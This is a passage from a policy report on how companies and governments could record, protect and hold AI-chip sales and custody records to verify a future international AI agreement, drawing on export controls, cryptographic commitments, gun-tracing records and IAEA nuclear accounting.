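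Foundries that only make chips to other firms' designs would not have to provide the security mechanisms, but they might have to provide information, since the power to demand it covers people involved in manufacture. Commerce could perhaps use this power to ask TSMC for the identifiers of the chips it has made, which would show how many exist even when later records are missing. However, the information must concern chips that are going abroad, and TSMC may not know which ones are.

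The largest omission is deliberate. The amendment states that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States.

### Sales that no rule reaches

These rules all exist to keep chips from certain foreign buyers, so they largely leave out chips that stay in the United States. The Ohio company's server, for example, was sold twice inside the country in 2026, first by the server maker to a distributor and then by the distributor to the cloud company. Neither sale was an export, so Part 762 generally did not apply. The duty to keep records begins only with the sale to Brazil in 2028, and by then the distributor may have deleted its files or closed. If the server had stayed in Ohio until somebody scrapped it, the export rules would never have required a record of it.

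Some chips are never sold in the ordinary sense. Google receives its TPUs from Broadcom and installs many of them in its own American data centers. No export rule requires Google to record where those chips go after that.

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that most of the world's recent AI computing power is in the United States. Import declarations cover many of these chips, and companies keep invoices for tax purposes, but these documents generally give only quantities and values. Under an international agreement, other governments would want to check what the United States declared at least as closely as Washington would want to check their declarations. As things stand, the United States would have better records of chips it sold abroad, to Malaysia for example, than of chips at home.

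BIS probably can't close this gap alone. It bases these rules on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes it to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to create a general duty to record domestic sales. The H200 rule suggests a partial way around this, because it makes information about domestic sales a condition of an export license. BIS could likewise require applicants to record the serial number of every chip they sell domestically. That would work for Nvidia and AMD, which want to export, but not for a company that builds chips only for its own use.

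US export law can still apply when one foreign company sells an American-designed chip to another, and foreign resellers can face penalties. But Avellar and Grunewald think that tracking chips through foreign companies may be impractical unless those companies' governments cooperate, because it would require access to the companies' files. The original American exporter also has little obligation to help, because it is generally not liable for what a reseller does unless it knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. However, the exporter cannot deliberately avoid finding out.

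Other countries' laws would have to fill these gaps. The European Union's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation has a rule much like the American one. Exporters of controlled goods must keep documents that identify the goods, the quantity, the exporter, the consignee and, if known, the end user. They must keep these documents for at least five years from the end of the year of export. This rule too covers exports and quantities, so the records would not give an inspector the serial numbers of chips in a German data center.

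Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and China also have export-control systems, and an agreement would depend heavily on company records there. Almost all advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and Singapore is a hub for the regional trade. China's records would be the hardest to replace, because when a Chinese company designs a chip, has it made in China and sells it to a Chinese cloud provider, there may be no foreign seller whose records an inspector could compare with the buyer's.

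## What each record must contain and who must create it

US export rules only require companies to keep the records they already produce. A retention mandate would have to specify which records they must create. The simplest design is one entry for each event in a chip's history, such as a sale or a move to another building. An inspector could then sort all the entries for one serial number by date to see who has held the chip.

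### What an entry contains

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a complete treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Each state would submit a register with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips and the network connections between them, and update it every 90 days. A register like this describes what a state has on a given day. To show how a chip got there, each entry also needs a date, a sender and a receiver. Here is an entry for an invented sale:

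| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number and electronic identifier of each board, and the server's serial number | Board 7001 and seven others, in server S-42 |
| Model | Maker, full model name and part number | Nvidia H100 SXM |
| Performance | Speed and memory as shipped | 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second; 80 GB |
| Event | One item from a fixed list | Sale |
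| Date | Day of the event, and day of the entry if later | June 14, 2026 |
| Sender | Legal name, company registration number, address | The server maker |
| Receiver | The same, plus any parent company | The distributor |
| Site | Street address where the chip is going | The distributor's warehouse |
| Linked documents | Numbers of the order, invoice and shipping papers | Invoice 5518, air waybill 0923 |

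The model name has to be exact. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a plug-in card that is about a quarter slower than the SXM version in the table, so if an entry lists only "H100", a later inspector could not tell which version it covers.

Linked documents are useful because some of them come from other companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors compare export paperwork with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading (the papers that travel with air and sea freight), and the warehouse's receiving report. Unlike an invoice, a receiving report shows that the server arrived.

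### Serial numbers and cryptographic keys

An AI chip sits inside several larger pieces of equipment, and most of them have their own identifiers:

- The die is the piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Factories commonly burn an identifier into it during testing, as Cankaya describes, but nobody can see it on the finished product. Dies also don't match chips one to one, since a Blackwell chip has two.
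- The package joins the die or dies to the memory. Nvidia gives each packaged chip a unique identifier, the UUID, which software can read but which does not appear on any label.
- The board holds the package and has a serial number. It is on a sticker with a bar code, and software can read the same number.
- The server has a serial number from its maker.
- In systems built as a whole rack, Nvidia's software can report the serial number of the chassis and the chip's slot and tray. Nvidia also ships the rack's switch trays, which connect the chips, with a secret key for proving their identity.

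The board's serial number is probably the best basis for a mandate, because a warehouse worker can scan it and a data center can read it from a running machine. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support page on finding failed chips, the serial number is also easier to search for than the UUID. Large operators might not need to open their servers, because the remote management tools in Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers can list the serial numbers of the chips inside, although some servers lack this feature (Nvidia, 2023).

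Nvidia warns that several chips on the same board may share a serial number, so an inspector who counted serial numbers could undercount the chips. Each entry should include the chip's UUID if the holder can read it, and state whether any serial number belongs to a board, a server or something else.

A printed number is also weak evidence by itself, because anyone can copy it onto another sticker. A cryptographic key is much harder to copy. Nvidia's recent chips each contain a secret key, and Nvidia certifies a matching public key. To check a chip, an inspector's computer sends it a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its secret key. The computer checks the signature with the public key. A different chip could not produce the right signature, and a recording of an old reply would be useless because the random number changes every time. This process, called attestation, works identically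 on single Blackwell chips and on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

Attestation only works when a chip is switched on, so it can't identify a server in a sealed box. A mandate could address this by requiring the designer to record each chip's public key with its serial number at the factory. Distributors would then only have to scan bar codes, and an inspector years later could use the factory entry to check whether a chip in a rack matches the paperwork. Without that entry, the inspector could confirm that the chip was genuine but might struggle to prove which records belonged to it.

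Better identifiers than serial numbers may become available. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses engraving identifiers on the wafer, or adding circuits whose random manufacturing variations work like a fingerprint, but it lists the security of these methods and their effect on chip performance as open questions. A mandate need not wait for them, because ordinary serial numbers already identify chips far better than an invoice for "40 servers" does.

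### Who records each event

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a registry that follows chips from fabrication to destruction as feasible in the near term, and compares it to the accounts that nuclear operators keep of their material. A retention mandate would need to cover the same span, with somebody responsible for every event:

| Event | Who records it | The detail most likely to go missing |
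|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Foundry, packaging firm and designer | How many chips passed testing |
| Assembly into a server | Server maker | Which boards are in which server |
| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer, separately | The buyer's legal name and parent company |
| Delivery | Receiver, with the carrier's papers | The address where the goods really arrived |
| Installation | Data-center operator | Building, rack and network connections |
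| Move | Operator at each end | The new address, if the owner stays the same |
| Repair or replacement | Operator and repair firm | Serial numbers of both the old and new boards |
| Lease | Owner and lessee | Who physically has the chip |
| Insolvency | Court-appointed administrator | An inventory before the assets are sold |
| Destruction | Owner and recycler | Serial numbers, instead of a weight in kilograms |

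A lease needs an entry when possession of the hardware changes, because a leasing company may own servers it never physically holds. Renting computing time through the cloud needs no entry, since the chip stays where it is.

An insolvent company may soon cease to exist, so the law would have to make the administrator, or any lender that repossesses the servers, responsible for creating the records. Otherwise they could auction the contents of a data center as one lot without listing serial numbers, and the records for those chips would end with the bankrupt company.

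Repairs can also change how a chip responds to an electronic check. Nvidia permanently disables faulty memory in some Hopper chips during diagnostics. These chips then work normally but fail attestation with older driver software. A repair entry would help an inspector distinguish such a failure from tampering.

Records of destruction need the most care because every scrapped chip reduces the number that a state has to account for. Scher and colleagues would count broken chips as working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction. No such body exists yet, so a mandate would have to rely on certificates from recyclers instead. Another option, which Baker mentions, is to store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete and then destroy them.

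Chips sold before the law took effect would have no entries for those sales. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says existing chips are a challenge, but that inspectors could perhaps verify the owners and locations of many of them retroactively. Current owners could help by recording which chips they held on the day the law took effect. This inventory would not show how they got the chips, but later entries could be checked against it.

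### Where the sales channel gets thin

Most companies with these duties would be large and easy to find. According to Avellar and Grunewald, customers who don't buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker go through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors (mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) rarely sell to the final customer and usually work through resellers, which are numerous, smaller and spread around the world.

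A rule that reached a few dozen companies could therefore cover most sales down to the reseller. But it would miss the sale by the reseller, which determines which data center gets the chip. The biggest cloud companies probably buy few chips from resellers, so the gap may affect only a minority of chips. But smugglers would choose to buy from resellers because the rule doesn't cover those sales.

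One remedy is to involve the buyer. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024), a design for tracking electronic components, treats a transfer as incomplete until the recipient confirms it. The recipient also reads each device's identifier electronically, and the system flags any unrecognized identifier. A small reseller could not easily read the identifiers inside a boxed AI server, but it could scan the server's serial number and rely on the server maker's list of the boards inside. The law could also make distributors collect the final customer's name and address from the reseller. A dishonest reseller could still lie, but it would risk its relationship with a supplier it needs.

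Inspectors may not need perfect coverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably catch diversion, because a data center for training the most advanced models needs a great many chips. This argument is more convincing for careless resellers, whose missing entries would be scattered among many customers, than for a front company that exists to supply one secret site.

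### One board, five holders

Board 7001, from the table of fields, passes through five companies:

1. In April 2026 Nvidia sells it to a server maker, which installs it with seven other boards in server S-42.
2. In June the server maker sells S-42 to a distributor.
3. In July the distributor sells S-42 to a small reseller.
4. In August the reseller sells S-42 to a cloud company in Ohio, which installs it.
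5. In February 2028 the board develops a fault. The cloud company returns it to the server maker under warranty and receives board 9305 from the server maker's stock of spares.

If the reseller goes bankrupt and its files disappear, an inspector can still trace the chips. The distributor has a record of selling them to the reseller, and the cloud company has a record of buying them from the reseller.

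Now suppose the server maker never listed which boards were in S-42. The next three sales identify only the server, so board 7001 drops out of the records after April. The cloud company can fix this by recording the boards' serial numbers when it installs the server. If S-42 had gone to a secret site, nobody would record them, and inspectors would be looking for eight boards without knowing their numbers.

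Warranty replacements are the easiest entries to overlook and the hardest to reconstruct later. If the repair ticket lists only "one GPU replaced", the records still place board 7001 in Ohio. An inspector who visits in 2031 finds eight boards in S-42, as expected, but one of them is 9305. Board 7001 could be in a scrapyard, or somebody could have repaired it and sold it to a secret site. Because the rule holds the last recorded holder responsible, the cloud company would be responsible for a board it had properly returned. One line with both serial numbers ("7001 out, 9305 in"), signed by both companies, would have documented the exchange and cleared the cloud company.

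Such replacements are rare. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The rate is rough because it amounts to only about five chips, but at that rate a country with a million chips would replace about 4,500 a year.

### Chips that nobody sells

When Nvidia sells a chip, both it and the buyer have a reason to record the sale. But if a company orders chips for its own data centers, the outside records end at delivery. TSMC has manufacturing records for Google's TPUs, and Broadcom has a record of delivering them to Google. If Google then installs them in its own buildings, an inspector has no customer, distributor or invoice to check Google's account against. A company that dealt directly with the foundry would leave even fewer outside records.

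Inspectors would have to start by monitoring the factories, as Shavit proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. But counting the dies on the wafers would overstate the number of working chips, because some dies fail their tests. If a company received 100,000 dies and recorded 30,000 failures when only 20,000 had failed, it would have 10,000 unrecorded working chips. The firms that test and package the chips should therefore record how many passed. Inspectors could also check these records against memory makers' deliveries, because each chip model uses a known number of memory stacks. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring all these stages, including memory production.

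The duty to record installation also has to fall on whoever operates the data center, whether or not a sale came first.

### Which chips and which owners

US export controls mostly set their limits per chip, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The rules BIS issued in October 2023 generally covered data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, even if the buyer wanted only one. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824.

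The draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to declare any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 gigabytes). Chips would count as a cluster if they were in the same place or had fast connections between them. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers would be just within the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at half their maximum 8-bit speed, the chips would need about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size above which the draft would ban training.

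Other proposals have much higher limits. Scher and Thiergart discuss registering data centers that use more than 1 megawatt, equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. The November 2026 export rule on remote access starts at 12 million TPP, about 47 times the draft treaty's limit.

A cluster limit makes sense for declarations but works badly for sales records, because a seller often can't know what the buyer will connect the chips to. A reseller could sell two eight-chip servers to each of ten companies without any company exceeding the limit. Someone who controlled all ten would have 160 H100s. Scher and colleagues would only require states to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of such loose chips, since they expect few to remain once states have declared their clusters. They might be right at the start of an agreement, but if the mandate exempted small sales, inspectors would have no way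 to check.

It would be safer to make sellers record every sale of chips above a performance limit, however small, and to require only owners with more than 16 H100-equivalents to keep records of installations and moves. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest limiting tracking to particular chips or volumes to protect individuals' privacy. A hobbyist with one H100 would appear in the seller's records but would not have to keep their own.

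The performance limit should probably be lower than the export limit and include memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, less than half the 2023 export limit, but gave it 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the H100 has. The draft treaty's cluster limit would allow 106 H20s if they were judged by speed alone, but only 13 if they were judged by memory. A record-keeping law that copied the 2023 speed limit would have left out the H20, and nobody could add those sales to the records later.

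## Protecting records from alteration and loss

A company that keeps its own chip records can also rewrite them. Suppose a cloud company bought 1,000 AI servers in 2026. In 2030 its government joins an agreement and wants to leave 50 of the servers off its declaration, so the company deletes 50 entries and renumbers the rest. An inspector could detect the change by checking the distributor's records, but if the distributor is in the same country, the government can order it to delete its records of the same 50 servers. The two sets of records would then match.

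Al Ramiah and colleagues call for a "tamper-proof" registry of chips. That is hard to build because somebody has to run the database, and a government can bribe or order that person to change it. Making changes detectable is much easier. Cankaya asks TSMC to publish a cryptographic commitment, a short value computed from its records that reveals nothing about them. If a company publishes one in 2026 and shows the records to an inspector in 2031, the inspector can repeat the computation and check whether the result matches the 2026 value.

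### Hashes, salts and timestamps

The computation uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256-bit (32-byte) hashes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of a serial number changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to work backward from a hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

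Hashing alone would not keep a chip record secret, because chip records are easy to guess. A competitor trying to learn who bought a batch of boards might have to consider a million serial numbers, 365 dates and 1,000 plausible buyers, or 365 billion combinations. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second could try them all in about six minutes. The company can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number, to each record before hashing it. The competitor would then have to guess the salt too, and a 256-bit salt has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The company stores each salt with its record and gives both to the inspector.

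A hash also doesn't show when the company computed it. In 2030 the company could hash a forged file and claim that the hash dated from 2026, so an outsider has to receive the hash and record the date, which is called trusted timestamping. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard way to do this and compares it to notarization. A company sends a signed statement to an online service. The service checks the signature, adds the statement to a log that it can extend but not edit, and returns a receipt. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, published the design for software supply chains, but the design can also cover hardware.

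The company can send the service a hash instead of the records themselves, so the service never learns who the company's customers are. The company can also register the same hash with several services, preferably in different countries, in case one closes or agrees to backdate an entry.

The company can rewrite a record freely until it registers the hash. If it registers once a quarter, it can alter the record of a January 2 sale until the end of March. Daily registration would be safer and would add very little burden, since the company can combine a day's records into one hash.

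### From four records to 20 million

Suppose the server maker that sold server S-42 on June 14, 2026 sold three others that day: S-41, S-43 and S-44. It combines the four records like this:

1. It attaches a new salt to each record and hashes it. Call the results h41, h42, h43 and h44.
2. It joins h41 and h42 end to end and hashes them to get L. It does the same with h43 and h44 to get R.
3. It joins L and R, hashes them to get a single value, the root, and registers the root with a timestamp service.

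In 2031 an inspector asks about S-42. The company hands over the record, its salt, and the hashes h41 and R, which reveal nothing about the other three sales. The inspector hashes the record with its salt to get h42, hashes h41 and h42 together to get L, and hashes L and R together to get the root. If the result matches the registered root, the record has not changed since June 14, 2026.

If the company had changed the distributor's name, h42, L and the root would all be different. To hide the forgery, the company would need to find false values for h41 or R that still produced the old root, which would require breaking the hash function.

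This structure is called a Merkle tree. Proving that a record belongs to a set of four takes two hashes, and each doubling of the set adds one more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that roughly 20 million physical AI chips had shipped by late 2025. With one record per chip, a proof would take 25 hashes, because 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million and 2²⁵ is about 33.6 million. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 800 bytes. With ten records per chip, a proof would take 28 hashes.

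The web already uses Merkle trees in this way. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The goal is for browsers eventually to reject any certificate missing from the logs, which would force issuers to log them all. Chip buyers could apply similar pressure by refusing any server that arrives without a receipt for the sale, although a smuggler's customers would still accept one.

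### Declaring everything and revealing it in steps

States have a stronger reason than companies to keep such records secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a state fears that revealing the information needed to show its compliance will make it less safe. Nuclear negotiators are familiar with this problem, because a state that accurately lists its weapons sites also shows adversaries where to strike.

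In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that cryptography could help. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explored how states reluctant to declare their warheads could commit to an inventory early. The most detailed treatment, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019), applied the idea to North Korea. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the outset, but North Korea had reason to fear that the talks would collapse and leave the Americans with a list of targets.

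Under the proposal, North Korea would write the full declaration, put it in a Merkle tree and hand over only the root. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the country with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly a mile. That gives 151,200 points, each with its own place in the tree. They expect only 100 to 200 points to contain a site, and North Korea would commit to a statement that nothing is there for each of the others. Nobody could tell from the hashes which points contain a site.

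Each site's entry has two layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates, its status and a hash of the inner layer. The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer layer when negotiations reached that site and the inner layer just before inspectors arrived. The entry also includes two random numbers. North Korea supplies one as a salt. The inspectors supply the other, which shows that North Korea prepared the entry after receiving that number.

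North Korea would freeze production, agree not to move weapons between sites and then reveal the sites one at a time. Each inspection that matched the declaration would give the United States more confidence in the part it had not yet seen, especially if inspectors chose the sites at random. North Korea might prefer to start with sites that the Americans already knew about. If the talks broke down after ten sites, the rest would stay secret.

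The empty grid points matter if the United States suspects an undeclared site. It would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open that point in the tree. If the declaration listed a site there, inspectors could wait until that site's turn for inspection, but otherwise they would go and look. North Korea would know this when it wrote the declaration, so leaving out a site would be risky.

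A state could prepare a similar declaration of its AI data centers now, without a treaty partner, and reveal it in stages after joining an agreement. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state acting alone could show that some of its missile silos are empty. The state would commit to a declaration, let a public random-number generator choose which silos to check, and open those silos to view by satellite. A public random number could also replace the one that inspectors supply in the North Korean scheme.

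Chips are harder to keep in place than missiles because they fit in an ordinary truck. A large country also receives more of them every week, so a single declaration would soon be out of date. For changing inventories, Philippe and colleagues suggest periodic commitments. The state signs each new commitment together with a hash of the previous one, which binds it to the whole series. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, apply the same principle to individual warheads, giving each a "passport" of linked commitments. This is close to what a chip's chain of custody needs. Perry and Zhukov also add zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. A state could use one to show that its committed records list fewer than a million chips, without disclosing where any of them are.

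Linked commitments also make it harder for a company to register one root for its true records and another for a false set, then decide years later which to open. The law should allow each company only one signed series of commitments, in a log that looks the same to everyone. To correct an honest mistake, the company would add a new entry that refers to the old one and leave the old one in place.

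### False and missing entries

A commitment shows that a record has not changed, but the record may have been false from the start. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for real ones already sent to China. If somebody had committed to an inventory of those stickers, every hash would have matched. The signature and timestamp would still have shown who vouched for the inventory and when, but inspectors would have been needed to find the false entries.

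An inspector also cannot tell from a root whether the company left something out. A tree of 850,000 chips looks just as valid as a tree of 940,000. The North Korean scheme deals with omissions by letting the other side name a suspicious place and check it. For chips, the other side would name a serial number, but a 13-digit serial number has ten trillion possible values, too many to give each a place in the tree. Philippe and colleagues mention more complicated structures that avoid storing every empty place. With these, a state could prove that a chip was absent from its records, but an inspector would first have to learn of the chip from somewhere else, such as the seller's records.

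Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Cryptographers had expected for years that SHA-1, an older function, would fail, and researchers eventually produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A similar failure of SHA-256 in the 2030s would not automatically endanger honest records from 2026, because a forger would have to match an existing hash, which is harder than preparing two matching files together. Companies can combine two hash functions so that a forger has to break both. Perry and Zhukov pair an American family of hash functions with a Russian one, so that neither country has to trust the other's standard. If doubts arise about a function, companies that still have their old records should register them again under a new function before anyone breaks the old one.

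### Keeping the records readable

The timestamp log makes changes to a company's records detectable, but it holds only a 32-byte root, and nobody can reconstruct the records from that. The company could still lose its records or falsely claim to have lost them.

Storage is cheap enough that every company can keep several copies of its records. At one kilobyte per record, 20.2 million records take up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The company should keep copies in at least two places, with one disconnected from its network so that a hacker or faulty update can't erase them all. Because of the commitment, an inspector can check any copy against the root, so even one from a former employee's laptop would be good evidence if its hashes matched.

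Changing a record's format can change its hash, because a hash depends on every character. Suppose a distributor changes its database software in 2029 and the new program writes "14/06/2026" where the old one wrote "2026-06-14". The information is the same, but none of the hashes match. The mandate should specify a plain text format, with a fixed order of fields and a fixed way to write dates, and require companies to keep the original files unaltered. Companies can still convert copies for daily use.

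If a company encrypts its records and loses the key, no one can read them. If it loses only the salts, an inspector can read the records but can't check them against the root. Each backup should therefore include the salts. The company can also split the encryption key into five parts, any three of which are enough to rebuild it. Its auditor and its law firm could each hold one part. The company's signing key needs protection too, because a thief could use it to sign false entries. Receipts would at least show which entries the company registered before the theft.

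A company that goes bankrupt stops paying for cloud storage, and the provider may delete its files before anyone asks for them. To prevent this, the company has to arrange regular deposits of encrypted records with an outside custodian while it is still financially healthy, pay for them in advance, and give the custodian a way to obtain the key if the company closes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses ways to protect sensitive data in storage, including encryption, physically secure data centers and storage in the owner's country. Local storage would reassure companies, but it would let a government that wanted to destroy the records reach every copy.

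Deliberate destruction is the hardest case because it can be difficult to distinguish from an accident, such as a warehouse fire. The best protection is an outside copy, held by someone beyond the control of the state that would benefit from its loss. The law can also remove the incentive to destroy records. If a company registered a root but can't produce the records behind it, inspectors could count the chips that its suppliers sold to it as still in its possession until it accounts for them. For this to work, the company should register the number of records with each root, so that everyone knows how many are missing.

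Regular checks would reveal losses before an agreement depends on the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors could decide which AI training or usage data a company must store by choosing hashes at random, without seeing the data itself. Chip records are small enough to keep in full, but an auditor could use the same method to test whether they still exist. Each year the auditor would pick 300 hashes and ask for the records and salts behind them. If 1% of the records were missing at random, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. A company that deleted only 50 of a million records would probably pass, so the test is much better at detecting neglect than a careful attempt to hide a few servers.

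## Who should hold the records

A cryptographic commitment would expose a company that changed its chip records, but it would not make the company hand them over. Inspectors in 2031 will need a custodian who still has the records and is willing or required to produce them.

Each company could keep its own records, or a national regulator, an international body or an independent third party such as a nonprofit could hold them. The records could also stay in their home country while companies deposit commitments to them abroad. Under any of these arrangements, somebody has to be able to compel companies to hand over their records, and rival states have to believe what they are shown. The archive also has to protect secrets, survive a change of government and open quickly once an agreement exists.

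How quickly governments would need the records depends on the agreement. Under the timetable that accompanies Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, governments would find every cluster of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, relying heavily on sales records.

| Custodian | Power to compel | Trust by rival states | Protection of secrets | Survival of a change of government | Speed of access |
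|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | None over other companies | Low | Best, since nobody else sees the files | Fair, since there is no single archive to erase | Slow without an order to collect everything |
| National regulator | Strong at home, weak abroad | Low | Fair, but one break-in exposes a whole country | Poor | Fast, if the government cooperates |
| International body | Only through its member states | High, if rivals share control | Weak, if members see one another's data | Good | Fast once it exists |
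| Independent third party | Only through contracts or national law | Depends on its location and funding | Fair, or good if it holds only encrypted copies | Good, if it is abroad | Fast, if it has the keys |
| National records, commitments abroad | Strong at home, weak abroad | Moderate, since rivals can detect changes | Good | Fair, since destruction is possible but obvious | Fast, if the government cooperates |

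### Gun dealers keep their own records

American gun law is a working example of leaving records with companies. Licensed manufacturers, importers and dealers must record the guns they acquire and sell, and keep the records on their own premises. When police recover a gun at a crime scene, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can trace it by serial number. It asks the manufacturer or importer who bought the gun, then asks that buyer the same question, and continues until a dealer names the first retail customer.

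ATF conducted 614,995 firearm traces in fiscal year 2024, when there were about 129,000 active licensees, according to its proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (May 2026). A trace usually ends at the first retail sale, because dealers' records don't cover later private sales.

Congress has barred ATF from spending money to centralize firearms licensees' records since fiscal year 1979, at first through annual budget laws and then, in fiscal year 2012, permanently. A 1986 law also prohibits a federal registry of guns, gun owners or gun sales.

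The same kind of trace would work for a single chip. If inspectors found board 7001 at an undeclared site, they could follow it from Nvidia to the server maker, the distributor and the reseller. But a trace has to start with a chip already found. To calculate how many chips a country should have, inspectors would need every company's sales at once, and Congress has barred ATF from assembling the equivalent list for guns. A chip law that left records with companies would therefore have to let the government collect them all when an agreement took effect. Collecting them should be much easier than collecting gun records, since a few dozen companies handle most chip sales down to the reseller.

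### What happens to a closed dealer's files

ATF's *§ 478.127 Discontinuance of business* requires a gun dealer that closes for good to send its records to ATF within 30 days, normally to a records center in West Virginia. If another licensee takes over the business, it receives the records and can keep them or send them to ATF. In June 2025 ATF held about 1.3 billion images of records and was receiving about 6.8 million closed dealers' records a month. Its staff cannot search the images by a person's name or use text recognition to search them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that the imaging system itself was lawful, although ATF had not always complied with the spending ban.

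Gun tracing often relies on this central archive. In 2024, ATF used closed dealers' files more than 20 years old in 48,319 traces, which it puts at about 21% of all traces that used closed dealers' files. That implies ATF used closed dealers' files of any age in roughly 230,000 traces, more than a third of the year's total. The archive also seems to have supplied nearly all the old records, since ATF counted only 49,920 successful traces in fiscal year 2024 that used records over 20 years old from any source. This is probably because from 1985 to 2022 dealers could throw away records after 20 years, while ATF kept what closed dealers had sent it.

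A chip mandate would need a similar archive, but it should not rely on owners to hand over their records when their businesses close, as the gun rule does. The owner of a smuggling front is unlikely to comply, so requiring regular deposits of records while companies are still operating would be safer.

Officials should be able to search a chip archive by serial number, but ATF's limits on searching by name are worth copying, at least until an agreement takes effect. An official could then trace one suspicious chip without being able to list everything that Google or Microsoft had bought.

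### An archive that one regulation can shrink

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers to keep records but lets regulators decide for how long, and regulators keep changing the period. At first, dealers had to keep their records permanently. A 1985 rule cut this to 20 years, and a 2022 rule extended it until the dealer goes out of business. ATF's 2026 proposal would return to a fixed period of 20 or 30 years. It would also set the first limit on how long ATF can keep closed dealers' files, again 20 or 30 years. On November 16, ATF's *Modernize* page still listed the change as a proposal.

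ATF argues that old records are rarely worth the cost of keeping them, because 89% of successful traces in fiscal year 2024 used records less than 20 years old. It also expects that holding fewer records would ease fears that it is building a registry. *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Firearm Records Retention Periods"* (2026), by the gun-control group Everytown, objects that the rule would let dealers destroy millions of important records and require ATF to do so. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, calls ATF's recent reforms a step in the right direction and argues that even the records dealers hold act as a "semi-decentralized registry" of gun buyers.

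ATF estimates that about 500 million of its images are more than 20 years old. The proposed limit runs from the date ATF received each record, so these images would not all be deleted at once. Still, a new administration could start deleting records from a national archive without a vote in Congress. As with the AI Diffusion Rule, the remedy is a statute, which should set how long companies keep chip records and how long BIS keeps any copies it receives.

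The gun proposal makes an exception for manufacturers and importers, which would still have to keep records of the guns they made or imported until they closed. ATF would then keep those records indefinitely. Prosecutors need these records to prove where a gun came from, and the records raise fewer privacy concerns because they rarely identify the final owner. Production records from TSMC and Nvidia might likewise be easier to place in a permanent government archive than sales records. They would not reveal who has the chips, but inspectors could use them to check whether later records add up to the total produced.

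### How nuclear inspectors use national accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to build them. Its agreements with these countries follow a template called INFCIRC/153. According to the IAEA, the committee that designed the template in 1970 wanted international safeguards to build on the work of a national organization in each state. Each government therefore runs its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the IAEA audits that system.

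The accounts pass through three sets of hands:

1. Each plant records the material it receives, ships and has on site, and keeps these records for at least five years.
2. The government sends the IAEA an opening inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, it reports each month's changes within 30 days of the month's end.
3. The IAEA combines the reports into its own inventory. Its inspectors visit the plants, compare the reports with the original records and measure the material themselves.

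The IAEA therefore has its own copy of the accounts, but the original records stay in the country.

National regulators enforce the accounting rules. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plant operators to report suspected losses promptly and sets the penalties for breaking its rules. The IAEA cannot fine a plant. If a government does not cooperate, the IAEA's board can call on it to act and can report it to the United Nations, but this is a slow way to obtain missing records.

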